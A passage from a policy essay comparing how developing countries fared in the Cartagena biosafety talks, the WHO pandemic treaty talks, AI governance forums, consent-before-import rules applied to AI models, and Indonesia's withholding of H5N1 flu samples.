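A delegate from Mali or Benin could attend the contact groups but had to argue over legal English at speed, because the groups had no interpreters and worked from English drafts. Two of these groups met on the same Sunday in January 2000, one on commodities with a Swiss chair and one on scope with a Canadian chair. The scope group redrafted its article to address all living modified organisms, subject to exceptions elsewhere in the text. This was much as the Like-Minded Group of developing countries wanted, even though Canada belonged to the rival Miami Group.

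Members of the Like-Minded Group also had trouble hearing each other. The group was too big for an ordinary meeting room, so it met in the plenary hall without microphones, and delegates sometimes had to shout.

Money was short throughout. Voluntary contributions paid for most of the meetings, and the secretariat had to raise funds session by session. Chee blames a few rich countries that had not wanted a protocol. She offers no evidence about their motives, but the arrangement did give unwilling donors an easy way to slow the talks down by not paying for the other side's travel.

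The last bargaining also took place away from the round table. Mayr met the blocs' spokespersons privately and postponed plenary sessions as the end approached. Most members of the Like-Minded Group first heard the final terms on labelling grain when their only choice was to accept them or lose the treaty. Perhaps any negotiation among more than 130 governments has to end this way. Those members could, however, control whom they sent into the private meetings and what instructions they gave.

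### Staffing the pandemic talks

The main pandemic talks ran from 2022 to 2025, and talks on the annex continue. Delegates had better facilities than at the biosafety talks but far more meetings. *Public health round-up* (2025) counts 13 formal sessions and many informal ones before governments settled the main text. Much of the informal work took place online, which saves air fares, but someone still has to spend time reading the drafts.

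In *Costing the intergovernmental negotiating body (INB) process*, Wenham, Potluru and Massard da Fonseca (2024) estimate that the talks cost about $201 million for 15 sessions. The negotiators met behind closed doors, so the researchers took the list of delegates from the 2021 assembly that launched the talks, assigned each a typical salary, and assumed that officials based in Geneva spent half their time on the treaty. They think the total is almost certainly too low.

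Of the total, governments' staff time accounted for $124 million, and flights, hotels and meals for two delegates from each country accounted for $27 million. That averages about $640,000 for staff and $140,000 for travel for each of WHO's 194 members. A fund that pays for travel therefore covers the smaller cost. Poor countries pay lower salaries, but they have fewer officials who can leave their other work for three years.

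Wenham and colleagues write that the unequal burden affects how much countries participate. Their calculation cannot confirm this, because it assumes that every country sends two travelling delegates to every session. It also does not give the actual size of any delegation.

Small delegations complained most often about meetings held at the same time. Health Policy Watch's *Gloves Come Off At Start of Last Round of Pandemic Agreement Negotiations* reports that India, speaking for WHO's South-East Asia region in early 2024, opposed "any parallel or breakaway sessions" that might leave small delegations out. Developed countries favoured such sessions because they save time. When four sessions run at once, a government with eight negotiators can send two to each, but a government with one negotiator misses three of them and learns what was agreed there afterwards.

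Governments were also amending the International Health Regulations, WHO's existing rules on the spread of disease, over the same period. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar quoted by Think Global Health, observed that the parallel talks strained developing countries, which usually have small diplomatic missions. She added that large delegations also struggled because they had to coordinate many government departments. That problem is still easier to manage than a shortage of staff.

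The overlap between the two sets of talks affected at least one result. Developing countries had proposed a new fund to prepare for pandemics. According to Third World Network, the WHO secretariat and the officials running the pandemic talks devised a weaker alternative, a mechanism for coordinating money from outside agencies. The negotiators on the health regulations adopted it at the last minute in May 2024, so a government that wanted the fund had to follow both sets of talks.

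The final stretch of the pandemic talks also favoured delegations that could work in shifts, because a delegate working alone late at night is more likely to let a clause pass unchallenged. Think Global Health's *Negotiators Finalize Terms for the Pandemic Agreement* mentions several sleepless nights before governments agreed on the text in April 2025.

### Who spoke

For *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations*, Cranston (2025) watched more than 15 hours of webcasts from the sessions between November 2023 and March 2024 and counted how often developing countries referred to each article of the draft. Upper-middle-income countries made 131 of these references, lower-middle-income countries 101 and low-income countries 48.

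Low-income countries made 17% of the references, close to their share of developing countries at the time, which was about a fifth. Members of WHO's African region made about 40%, slightly more than their share of developing countries. So the poorest governments did speak up, at least in public.

Cranston counted each statement made for a bloc once, under the country that read it out, so a middle-income country speaking for Africa raises the middle-income total. The figures also vary a lot between sessions, with upper-middle-income countries making 56 references at one and 19 at the next. Cranston did not count rich countries, which leaves open whether they spoke more. The webcasts covered only the public sessions, but small delegations said they had the most trouble keeping up in the closed ones.

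### Who writes the draft

Speaking often is of little use to a delegation if its proposals are left out of the text. Delegates to the pandemic talks argued from the start about how to record governments' proposals, and The Global Observatory's *A New Pandemic Agreement* (2025) describes a long delay before they discussed substance.

The dispute was over the Bureau, the small group of officials whom governments elect to run a negotiation and who usually prepare the drafts. One of the two co-chairs in these talks, Precious Matsoso, was South African, but many developing countries still distrusted the Bureau's texts. In late 2023 a negotiator from one of them told Geneva Health Files (2023), "We will simply not accept a text that does not reflect all proposals". Many of these governments thought the Bureau's text was weak and wanted to start from a stronger one. The starting text mattered because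 a government that wants to add a missing clause has to persuade all the others, including those that are happy with the draft and only have to wait.

Including every proposal creates a different problem by making the draft much longer. In March 2024 governments added so many amendments that the 29-page draft of the pandemic treaty grew to more than 100 pages. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the Bureau replied in April with a 23-page version it called "consensus-ready" and wanted to stop governments from proposing edits. Governments missed their May deadline and needed another year.

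The same argument came up again over the annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. Negotiators first worked from a composite text of all the governments' proposals, but by January 2026 the Bureau was writing its own text. In its *Statement to IGWG5 on the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026), the South Centre objects that the new text left out the detailed contracts that the African Group and the Group for Equity had drafted. The South Centre shares those blocs' view of what the annex should contain, but anyone with both documents could check its complaint.

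WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, pressed governments to finish in 2026, calling the last scheduled round probably the only chance of agreement. The African Group held out, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth, and governments extended the talks. Leaving this large bloc's proposals out of the draft had shortened the text without securing the bloc's agreement.

Mayr also wrote his own text, and brought it to Montreal as a non-paper, an informal draft with no official standing, based on the discussions in Vienna. But the blocs then commented on it in turn, and contact groups rewrote the parts they disputed, adding to the information a government would have to share about modified grain. Nobody had told the Like-Minded Group to stop proposing changes, and it was meanwhile drafting its own wording on commodities, though it did not get most of what it wanted there.

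A chair who has to shorten an unusable draft will always leave something out. The fairest safeguard is probably to publish a list of the proposals the chair dropped and give each bloc time to argue for restoring some of them. This would be slow, but it would hardly take longer than the year that followed the Bureau's attempt to close the text.

### The seats in AI forums

Many developing countries have lacked even a seat in AI governance. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, found that 118 countries took part in none of seven initiatives outside the United Nations.

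| Regional group | Countries in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

The gap was real, but the choice of initiatives made it look wider. One of the seven was a statement by the Group of Seven rich democracies, which no African government could have joined, and the only countries in all seven initiatives were the group's members. The count also excluded UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, in which every member state could take part.

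Since then governments have made more seats available. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual AI dialogue open to every member state. The smaller groups, which do more detailed work, have been slower to change. In November 2024 governments set up an international network of AI safety institutes to cooperate on testing advanced models. Of its ten initial members, Kenya was the only one from Africa and Singapore the only one from Southeast Asia.

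Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in drafting the Council of Europe's convention, but Okolo and Raji found that none of them had signed it by July 2025, and neither had any other country in what they call the Global Majority. None of the five is African, so an African government that signs now will take on duties it had no part in writing.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

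The AI summits have changed most. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused on severe risks from frontier models, and 28 countries, three of them African, signed its declaration. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

The series had become the AI Impact Summit by the time it reached New Delhi in February 2026. More than a hundred countries and international organisations sent delegations, and 92 countries had signed the declaration by March, according to a South Centre policy brief by Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish. Over half a million people attended. One of the declaration's seven themes is "secure and trusted AI", and the others are mostly about access, growth, skills and science.

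In New Delhi, AI companies committed to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages and cultures. Both commitments are useful to countries whose languages the big models handle badly. Testing in more languages could also reduce misuse, because a model that works poorly in Hausa may have weaker safeguards in Hausa. But neither commitment directly addresses models that could help build weapons or escape human control.

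The summit agenda began to move away from safety in Paris in 2025, under a European host, so developing countries did not start the shift. By then, governments in rich countries were also more interested in investment. India did give the summit a programme that suited many southern governments, as the brief says with approval. Any host can do this, since the host sets the agenda and invites the guests. An African host worried about cyberattacks on hospitals, for example, could put those first.

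Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Geneva has also hosted the UN dialogue, which will go to New York. Narayanan and Danish point out that both cities pose logistical and visa problems for participants. They want organisers to hold later sessions in developing countries and set aside money for delegates from those countries.

### The scientific panel and the vote on it

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than for their governments. The UN's *Panel Members* lists their nationalities, and 20 of them are from developing countries if China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are included. One of the two co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa, is from the Philippines.

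Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, counted the members by workplace instead and found that over half work in Europe or North America, including nine in the United States. Only three of the eight African members work in Africa. The Senegalese member teaches at Princeton and the Egyptian member in Zurich.

Neither count is clearly right. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg, but he also helped found an AI centre at a public university in Burkina Faso and still leads research there. A scientist abroad may know her country's problems well and be freer to speak than colleagues at home, but her country's ministers don't have her nearby to ask for advice. Kherroubi Garcia himself thinks experience of several countries improves the panel's science.

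Panel members can affect which dangers governments take seriously, but they do not negotiate rules. The panel writes one main report a year, and CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* explains that this report must be relevant to policy without prescribing any.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the United Nations' mandate, according to the meeting record (UN, 2026). Ukraine objected only to the Russian member.

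The Assembly has 193 members, so 72 cast no vote. Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion* reports that small island states and smaller African countries were disproportionately absent. Its author, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, takes this as a sign of quiet dissatisfaction. That is possible, but there are more ordinary explanations. The Assembly often makes appointments without a vote, and it voted this time because the United States asked it to. A mission with three diplomats may well have sent them elsewhere that afternoon. States that fall far behind on their UN dues can also lose their vote, and at the same meeting the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to avoid this.

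If governments missed a vote on AI because their missions are small, they will have even more trouble following a negotiation.

### The Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, drew 163 national delegations, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, campaign groups and other organisations, CADE reports. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it. El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, said afterwards that many governments had been "eager to finally have a say", according to the transcript in the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

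Delegates to the Dialogue signed up in advance to speak, and the co-chairs drew on their remarks for a summary. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken for three minutes, the speeches would have taken more than eight hours, leaving little time for replies. By contrast, the five blocs at Mayr's round table had two days to discuss a handful of disputed points.

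Developing countries seem to have influenced the co-chairs' summary. More than half of the written suggestions submitted beforehand came from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs listed four areas of growing agreement. The first two focus on building capacity and on persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The G77 had asked for attention to much the same issues. But governments did not have to agree to the summary, and it does not bind any company or country.

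Attendance figures can therefore mislead. At another AI governance meeting in Geneva, in July 2025, the organisers announced that 76% of more than 9,000 participants came from developing countries (Digital Watch, *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue*, 2025). Officials in the audience at such an event may learn a lot and meet useful people, but they have no vote or veto, and no draft to amend.

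| Forum | Participation by developing countries | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Five Latin American states helped draft it; none had signed by July 2025 | Binding treaty |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Most of the countries attending; 92 signatories in all | Voluntary declaration |
| UN scientific panel | 20 of 40 members, by nationality | Annual scientific report |
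| UN Global Dialogue, 2026 | Most of the 163 national delegations | Co-chairs' summary |

So far, developing countries have been most numerous in forums that produce non-binding texts. Four forums are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern is not surprising, because governments are happy to invite everyone to a discussion but become more selective when the result may disadvantage them.

A foreign ministry with two people working on technology can join a dozen AI forums on paper but follow perhaps one. This is similar to the problem with the breakaway sessions that India objected to in Geneva. Brookings published the case for a patchwork of forums, which is that AI changes too fast for one central body and that separate efforts can adapt and learn more quickly. This may be right about speed, but it leaves small ministries with more forums than they can follow.

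The Group of 20 (G20), which includes most of the largest economies, may be the next place where governments negotiate wording on AI. Britain will chair it in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, as the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa have their own seats, but Bangladesh, Pakistan and Vietnam have none. The African Union has one seat for the continent's other 54 countries, while France, Germany and Italy each have a seat and share another through the European Union.

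Britain could narrow that gap cheaply by using Mayr's methods. It could send drafts and minutes to every government, pay for African officials to meet before each round, and let the African Union seat advisers from each region behind its speaker. The African Union would also have to agree in advance on what its speaker may accept, because there will be no time to consult 54 governments on the last night.

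## Consent before import

The main protection that developing countries won in the Cartagena Protocol is a right to be asked before modified seed arrives. Suppose a South African company wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed to farmers in Zambia, where nobody has planted that maize before. Both countries are parties, so the first shipment needs advance informed agreement. The treaty text, which is in the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), sets out the steps:

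1. The company or the South African government notifies Zambia's biosafety authority in writing. The notice describes the maize, the inserted gene and the intended use, and includes an existing risk assessment. It also gives the seed's legal status in South Africa, with the reason for any ban there, and the outcome of notices to other countries. South African law must require this information to be accurate.
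2. Zambia has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and point out anything that seems to be missing. In the same period it tells the company whether to wait for written consent or to go ahead if it hears nothing more for at least 90 days.
3. Zambia makes sure that somebody assesses the risk. It can do the work itself or require the company to do it, and it can make the company pay in either case.
4. Within 270 days of receiving the notice, Zambia approves the import, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. It must give reasons unless it approves without conditions.
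5. If new scientific evidence appears later, Zambia can change its decision. The company can also ask for a review, and Zambia then has 90 days to answer.

If Zambia misses a deadline, its silence does not count as consent. This protects a small authority, because otherwise companies could get their seed into the country by sending more applications than the staff could read. The company, however, may wait a long time. Days spent waiting for extra information do not count towards the 270-day period, and Zambia can extend that period by any length of time it specifies.

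A company that assesses its own seed has a conflict of interest. The authority can at least check the assessment against the Protocol's method, which compares the modified maize with the ordinary plant in the place where farmers would grow it. Field trials in South Africa would be useful evidence, but they would not establish how the maize might affect Zambian insects or mix with local varieties.

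### Grain and other exceptions

If the same company sells the same maize to Zambia as grain for milling, it does not have to notify Zambia. Under Article 11, a government that approves a modified crop for its own market must post the details within 15 days in the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's online database, if the crop might be exported for food, feed or processing. Zambia then has to notice the entry and apply its own import rules.

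A developing country without such rules can announce that it will decide before the first import, after a risk assessment and within 270 days. If it fails to decide, its silence means neither consent nor refusal, though in practice the grain will probably be imported.

| What crosses the border | What the Protocol requires |
|---|---|
| Seed for planting, first shipment | Notice to the importing country and its decision |
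| Later shipments of the same seed | No new procedure, though the importing country can ask for another risk assessment |
| Grain for food, feed or processing | No notice for each importer; the importing country's own rules apply |
| Organisms for use in a closed laboratory | No advance informed agreement if the laboratory meets the importing country's standards |
| Organisms in transit | No advance informed agreement, but the transit country can regulate them |
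| Human medicines that other international bodies deal with | The Protocol does not apply to their movement |
| Organisms the parties jointly list as unlikely to do harm | No advance informed agreement |

An importing country can also waive the procedure for particular organisms, or let a shipment travel at the same time as the notice.

### Acting without certainty

The right to refuse imports despite scientific uncertainty comes from Article 10.6 for seed and the almost identical Article 11.8 for grain. Under both, a lack of certainty "shall not prevent that Party from taking a decision, as appropriate".

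These clauses cover uncertainty that comes from insufficient information, so they fit a little-studied crop better than one that many people have studied without finding a problem. The International Trade Centre's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity*, a short summary of the treaty, is therefore a little too broad when it says they allow a ban even without scientific evidence of harm. A decision on seed also still requires a risk assessment, so a government must assess the risk before it can say that it does not know enough.

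The Protocol expressly requires a risk assessment for decisions on seed but leaves grain mostly to each country's own law. An exporter's right to request a review also covers only decisions on seed. The Protocol lets a government reconsider a refusal but never requires it to do so on its own initiative. World Trade Organization rules on food safety and plant health are stricter, since a government that restricts trade on incomplete evidence must seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

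### How often countries have used it

Countries have used the formal procedure much less than its prominence in the negotiations would suggest. *Analysis of Information for the Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness* (2020), by the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, draws on reports from more than 90 countries. Only 19 had received notice of an organism meant for release into the environment during the reporting period, and 15 had made a decision. Seven reported conditional approvals, two unconditional approvals and two refusals.

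The Clearing-House held 2,134 decisions by January 2020, up from 650 eight years earlier, but these include decisions on grain, presumably the majority. So the larger trade went through the procedure where developing countries had won less.

The right to consent before import may be valuable even though it was little used. Companies may not apply where they expect a refusal, and many countries had no one trying to sell them modified crops. But its low use means that most of the important decisions about modified crops in Africa and Asia were made outside the Protocol's procedure, under national law or by cabinet order.

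### Refusals, bans and approvals

African governments wanted stricter rules than the Protocol contained. In 2001 experts working under the Organisation of African Unity, the African Union's predecessor, completed a model biosafety law for its members to copy. It required approval for living modified organisms and products made from them, and made those responsible for harm strictly liable. The Like-Minded Group had failed to win either provision in Montreal. Ethiopia passed a similarly strict law in 2009, loosened it in 2015 and approved modified cotton in 2018.

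Southern Africa had a severe food shortage in 2002, and much of the American maize sent as aid was probably genetically modified. Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe would accept it only if it was milled first, so that farmers could not plant it. Zambia refused even milled maize because its government worried about the health of people who eat maize at almost every meal, and about losing exports to Europe. The government sent scientists abroad to study the question and confirmed the refusal after they returned.

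The Protocol was not yet in force, so these governments relied on their ordinary power to control imports. Milling was a good compromise because it kept the grain from being planted and still let people eat. Zambia's refusal of flour is harder to defend because people were already hungry. Mass famine did not follow, since donors found other food and the next harvest was good, but some Zambians probably had to wait longer for help.

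When nobody has to review an import ban, it can outlast the evidence behind it, as Kenya's did. In November 2012, Kenya's cabinet banned imports of genetically modified food after a French study reported tumours in rats fed modified maize. Kenya already had a biosafety law and an authority to apply it, but the cabinet did not wait for the authority to assess the evidence. The journal retracted the study a year later because its results were inconclusive, but the ban stayed until October 2022, when a new government lifted it during a severe drought. Opponents of the imports went to court, and judges have suspended imports more than once.

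Other countries have been approving crops, often ones that their own public institutes helped to develop:

- Bangladesh approved an insect-resistant aubergine in 2013.
- Nigeria approved an insect-resistant cowpea in 2019 and a modified maize in 2024.
- Ghana approved the cowpea in 2022.
- The Philippines approved Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

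### What refusal cost

The political scientist Robert Paarlberg made the best-known case against this caution in *Starved for Science* (2008). He argued that African governments had copied European rules under the influence of European donors, campaigners and food importers. Europeans lost little by rejecting modified crops because their farmers were already productive and their shops were full. African farmers were losing harvests to insects and drought, so the same policy did them far more harm.

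In *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017), Wesseler, Smart and colleagues estimated that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives if it had adopted insect-resistant maize in 2006. The range is wide because the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how many farmers would have planted the maize and how much more people would have eaten.

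There are several replies. Joining the Protocol did not stop South Africa from growing modified maize on most of its maize land. Companies designed many of the early crops for large farms that spray herbicide, so they offered little to a farmer weeding two acres with a hoe. Burkina Faso's farmers got good yields from modified cotton, but its fibres were shorter and sold for less, and the country gave it up. Defenders of precaution add that a government can lift a ban later but cannot recall a gene that has spread.

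These replies weaken Paarlberg's case without defeating it. Bangladesh's aubergine farmers have harvested more and spent less on pesticide, while small farmers elsewhere lost years waiting for a useful crop. But much of the damage seems to come from bans that nobody has to review. If Kenya's cabinet had needed to renew its ban every two years and publish the evidence each time, it would have had to explain in 2014 why it was still relying on a retracted study.

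### Has anyone required consent for AI?

In March 2024, India tried something close to advance informed agreement for AI. Its technology ministry told companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models to Indian users. Startups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later.

China has had such a rule since 2023. Companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. The rules are largely about political content, which shows how import controls on AI could carry a different risk from those on seeds. A government could use AI permits to control what people read, rather than just to protect a local company as it might with seed permits.

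Most countries without a frontier developer have nothing comparable. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of 20 such jurisdictions, among them Kenya, Nigeria, India and the European Union. They found 136 provisions on testing and evaluation, but only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one European and one Korean, apply to the company that built the model. The paper's abstract counts only the European one. Bills in Kenya and Nigeria would require providers to assess the risks of their systems, but neither had passed by the end of July 2026.

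European law is closer to notice than to consent. A developer must tell the European Commission when a model's training computation passes a set threshold, but does not need permission to release the model.

### What would count as an import?

A consent rule must first define which models it covers, as the Protocol defines "living modified organism". Proposals for AI treaties often use the amount of training computation as an initial filter, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). But an importing country cannot measure this from outside, so it would depend on the developer or the developer's home government for the figure.

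A rule requiring consent before import also has to define "import". When someone in Nairobi uses a chatbot that runs in a data centre in Virginia, only text crosses the border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. Kenya would have to treat offering the service to people in Kenya as the import. It could enforce the consent requirement through app stores, payment companies and telephone networks, or require the developer to appoint a local representative whom it could fine. Individuals could get around a block with software that disguises their location, but most banks and hospitals would not.

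Italy's data protection authority showed in 2023 that this can work. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country after the authority's order and restored it about a month later with changes to its privacy controls. But Italy is a rich market inside the European Union, and a company might leave a smaller market rather than comply.

The Protocol's rule on reviewing decisions fits cloud services quite well, because the developer can replace or switch off a model for everyone at once. But the developer can also put a different model behind the same name overnight, so the rule covering only the first shipment fits badly. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Japanese government's 2026 purchasing guideline deals with this by requiring checks before an AI system goes into use and again after a major model update, although it binds only companies that sell to the government.

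Consent before import is hardest to apply to downloadable models. A developer posts the parameters once on a public website and never exports them to Kenya in particular. Seed also multiplies, but more slowly, over a season. If Kenya later decided against the model, it could tell its own agencies and larger companies to stop using it, but it could not recall the copies.

An effective right of consent would therefore have to apply before the developer released the model anywhere. A refusal by Kenya would then block its release in Brazil and Japan too, and no country that builds models will give every other country a veto. That leaves control with the developer and its own government. Examples of such control in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers include withholding the parameters at first and widening access gradually as evidence comes in, according to *Global AI Governance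 Overview* (2025).

Consent seems easier to require for a model inside a physical product, such as a hospital scanner, which passes through customs and may already need approval as a medical device. But officials may not know which model the scanner uses. It may send its images to a model in another country, and the manufacturer can change suppliers after the sale. An importing country could ask manufacturers to name the model and report any replacement, but it could seldom check their answers.

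### What a refusal would protect against

Even a perfectly enforced import rule would cover only part of the risk from AI. Modified maize mostly threatens the fields where people plant it and the land nearby, so a country that keeps the seed out avoids most of the danger. But a criminal abroad can attack a Kenyan hospital using a model that Kenya has refused. Kenya's import decision would also do little to protect it if people in another country lost control of an AI system.

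Refusing an import would still help protect Kenya's own banks or clinics from a faulty model, and might hinder local criminals. This fits the view of Anton Leicht, a critic of these countries' AI policies whom Schwab and colleagues discuss. He thinks countries without frontier developers should focus on how people use models within their borders, because they have little hope of constraining the developers.

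Delay would also do more harm than it does with seed. A model might no longer be worth using after a 270-day wait, and the wait would hold back everything the model does, from translating medical leaflets to writing code. Paarlberg's criticism applies here too, but a wider range of people would lose out. If silence meant refusal, a regulator with four staff would block nearly every model or, more likely, everyone would ignore the regulator.

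Notice with a short waiting period looks more practical. The Protocol already lets an importing country choose this, by telling an exporter that it may proceed if it hears nothing more within a set time. An AI version of the notice could include the developer's safety tests, any dangerous abilities they revealed, any restrictions in other countries and an emergency contact. A regulator could object during the waiting period, and any ban should lapse unless the government renews it and gives reasons.

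Developers could probably supply this with little extra work. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that companies can sell the same model everywhere while giving detailed safety documents only to countries whose laws demand them. This weakens the hope that European law would automatically protect everyone else, but it also suggests that Ghana could ask for much of what the developer has already prepared for Brussels. Few countries currently ask for such documents. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions in the study require anyone to share the results with a named authority.

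Judging those results would be harder. Most of the rules that Schwab and colleagues examined name a type of test but don't say what counts as passing. Only two jurisdictions, India and the Australian state of New South Wales, have provisions on testing whether people can stop or override a system. A Ghanaian official could receive an honest report on such a test and still have no agreed standard for deciding whether the model is safe enough.

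### Certifying the developer's country

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose checking the developer's country instead of each model. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws and regulators met agreed minimum standards. The standards could include licences for frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Participating countries would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified countries or that were made using it anywhere in the supply chain. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries.

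The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where countries rely partly on international audits of one another's safety regulators. It also makes cheating less attractive, because if a country has to adopt the import ban to be certified, enforcement becomes the default and its government has to take deliberate steps to avoid it.

For a poor importing country, this has two advantages over advance informed agreement. The country would not need to assess every model itself, and its small market would count as part of a much larger one. Certification also applies to companies while they develop a model, so it could reduce dangers that an import permit cannot stop. Trager and colleagues expect that developing countries could join cheaply, especially if the organisation offers to monitor companies for them.

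They acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and the plan does not solve the problem of models that can be downloaded from an uncertified country. The plan also needs the largest markets to join. If the United States or China stayed out, members would have to give up many of the best models. A group of African states could not keep refusing those models for long, and both governments would know it.

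Trade law is probably less of an obstacle. Trager and colleagues argue that the import bans would fit within World Trade Organization exceptions for safety and security, particularly if they followed an agreed international standard. A country acting on a precautionary judgement that no other country shared would have a weaker case.

Certification could also harm the countries it is meant to protect. One of the proposal's models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues note that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. But Nigeria and South Africa were on its "grey list" from February 2023 to October 2025, and listing tends to make foreign banks and investors more cautious. Under an AI version, Nigeria, which has no frontier developers, might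 lose access to chips because it lacked a regulator for them.

Trager and colleagues would give seats on the organisation's board to countries without frontier AI, which might prevent this. Southern governments could also ask for a simpler rule that required certification only of countries where companies train frontier models. Nigeria could then join the import ban without having to pass the audit.

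## Withholding what others need: Indonesia's influenza viruses

A country with a small market puts little pressure on a foreign company by refusing to import its products, but can put much more on it by withholding something the company needs. Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that had begun to kill people, and the dispute that followed led to the PIP Framework, the 2011 rules on sharing pandemic influenza viruses.

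### Free samples and an Australian vaccine

For half a century, national laboratories sent influenza virus samples without charge to a few WHO centres in rich countries. The centres tracked how the virus was changing, prepared strains that would grow well in vaccine factories and gave them to manufacturers. According to *Indonesia fights to change WHO rules on flu vaccines*, by GRAIN, a group that supports small farmers, the network had no protection against companies patenting the viruses and no real commitment to sharing benefits.

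Indonesia's own rules called for a material transfer agreement with each specimen leaving the country, a health official named Soendoro said in a press report that Our World Is Not For Sale, a network of trade campaigners, appears to have reposted. This contract requires the sender's permission for commercial use and a plan for sharing the benefits. Officials scrapped the agreements to speed things up when bird flu caused a panic in 2005. After that, he said, samples went abroad on trust.

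An Australian company developed a vaccine from a strain that Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified H5N1 samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia stopped sending samples in late 2006, according to the legal scholar David Fidler's *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (2008), a careful and mostly critical study of the dispute. The government announced the halt in February 2007. It also signed a memorandum on making vaccines with the American company Baxter, which gave it a possible partner outside WHO's network.

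Indonesia had good reason to worry about supply. By March 2007 WHO had counted 277 human cases of avian flu worldwide, and Indonesia had the most deaths. *Indonesian avian flu stance reveals potential weakness in global system* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2007) quotes an Indonesian official who complained of an "unfair mechanism" because nobody guaranteed poor countries any of the vaccine made from their samples. At the time, factories could make a few hundred million doses of influenza vaccine a year for more than six billion people, and richer governments could order first.

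### Who owns a virus?

Indonesia argued that the samples were its sovereign property. It borrowed terms from the Convention on Biological Diversity and insisted that anyone using the samples get its consent and give it a share of the benefits.

Fidler finds the basic claim of sovereignty plausible. No treaty had set up the WHO network, and the health regulations then in force neither covered influenza nor required countries to share samples. He is less persuaded by the appeal to the Convention, which was meant to help countries profit from resources they had looked after. H5N1 had invaded Indonesia, and the government wanted to get rid of it. The Convention's parties had discussed bird flu as a threat to wildlife, not as a resource.

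This is a good argument about the Convention's purpose, but the wording favours Indonesia. The broad definition of genetic material does not exclude organisms that a country wants to get rid of.

The dispute also involved the revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in June 2007 and require governments to give WHO "public health information" about dangerous outbreaks. The United States said that withholding viruses would violate this duty, and WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, took much the same view. On that reading, information includes samples because surveillance depends on them. But the regulations list what a government must report, such as laboratory results and numbers of deaths, without mentioning samples. A separate article covers the transport of biological substances. Fidler sets out the case for each reading, and the text alone does not settle the matter.

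Indonesian officials gave their own account in *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (Sedyaningsih and colleagues, 2008). They write that most developing countries supported Indonesia, and that the dispute was about sovereignty, equity and the openness of the global system. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, co-wrote the paper, so it is best read as the government's case. The complaint about openness was justified, because a country that sent a sample could not reliably find out which companies later received it.

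The diplomat Richard Holbrooke and the journalist Laurie Garrett published the best-known attack on Indonesia's position in *The Washington Post* in August 2008. They called "viral sovereignty" an extremely dangerous idea because a virus that crosses borders threatens everyone. If H5N1 had started to spread easily between people in Java, laboratories elsewhere might have found out too late to prepare a vaccine. Supari made such criticism easier by suggesting in a book, without good evidence, that the United States might turn the samples into biological weapons.

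In a study of the same dispute, Irwin asks whose security the term "health security" refers to. Indonesia was helping provide early warning, but other countries would get most of the vaccine.

Fidler notes that a duty to share samples for surveillance would still leave room to bargain over vaccines. But Indonesia had little way of sharing samples for surveillance alone, because the same WHO centres handled both surveillance and vaccine work, and no contract kept the two separate.

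### From refusal to agreement

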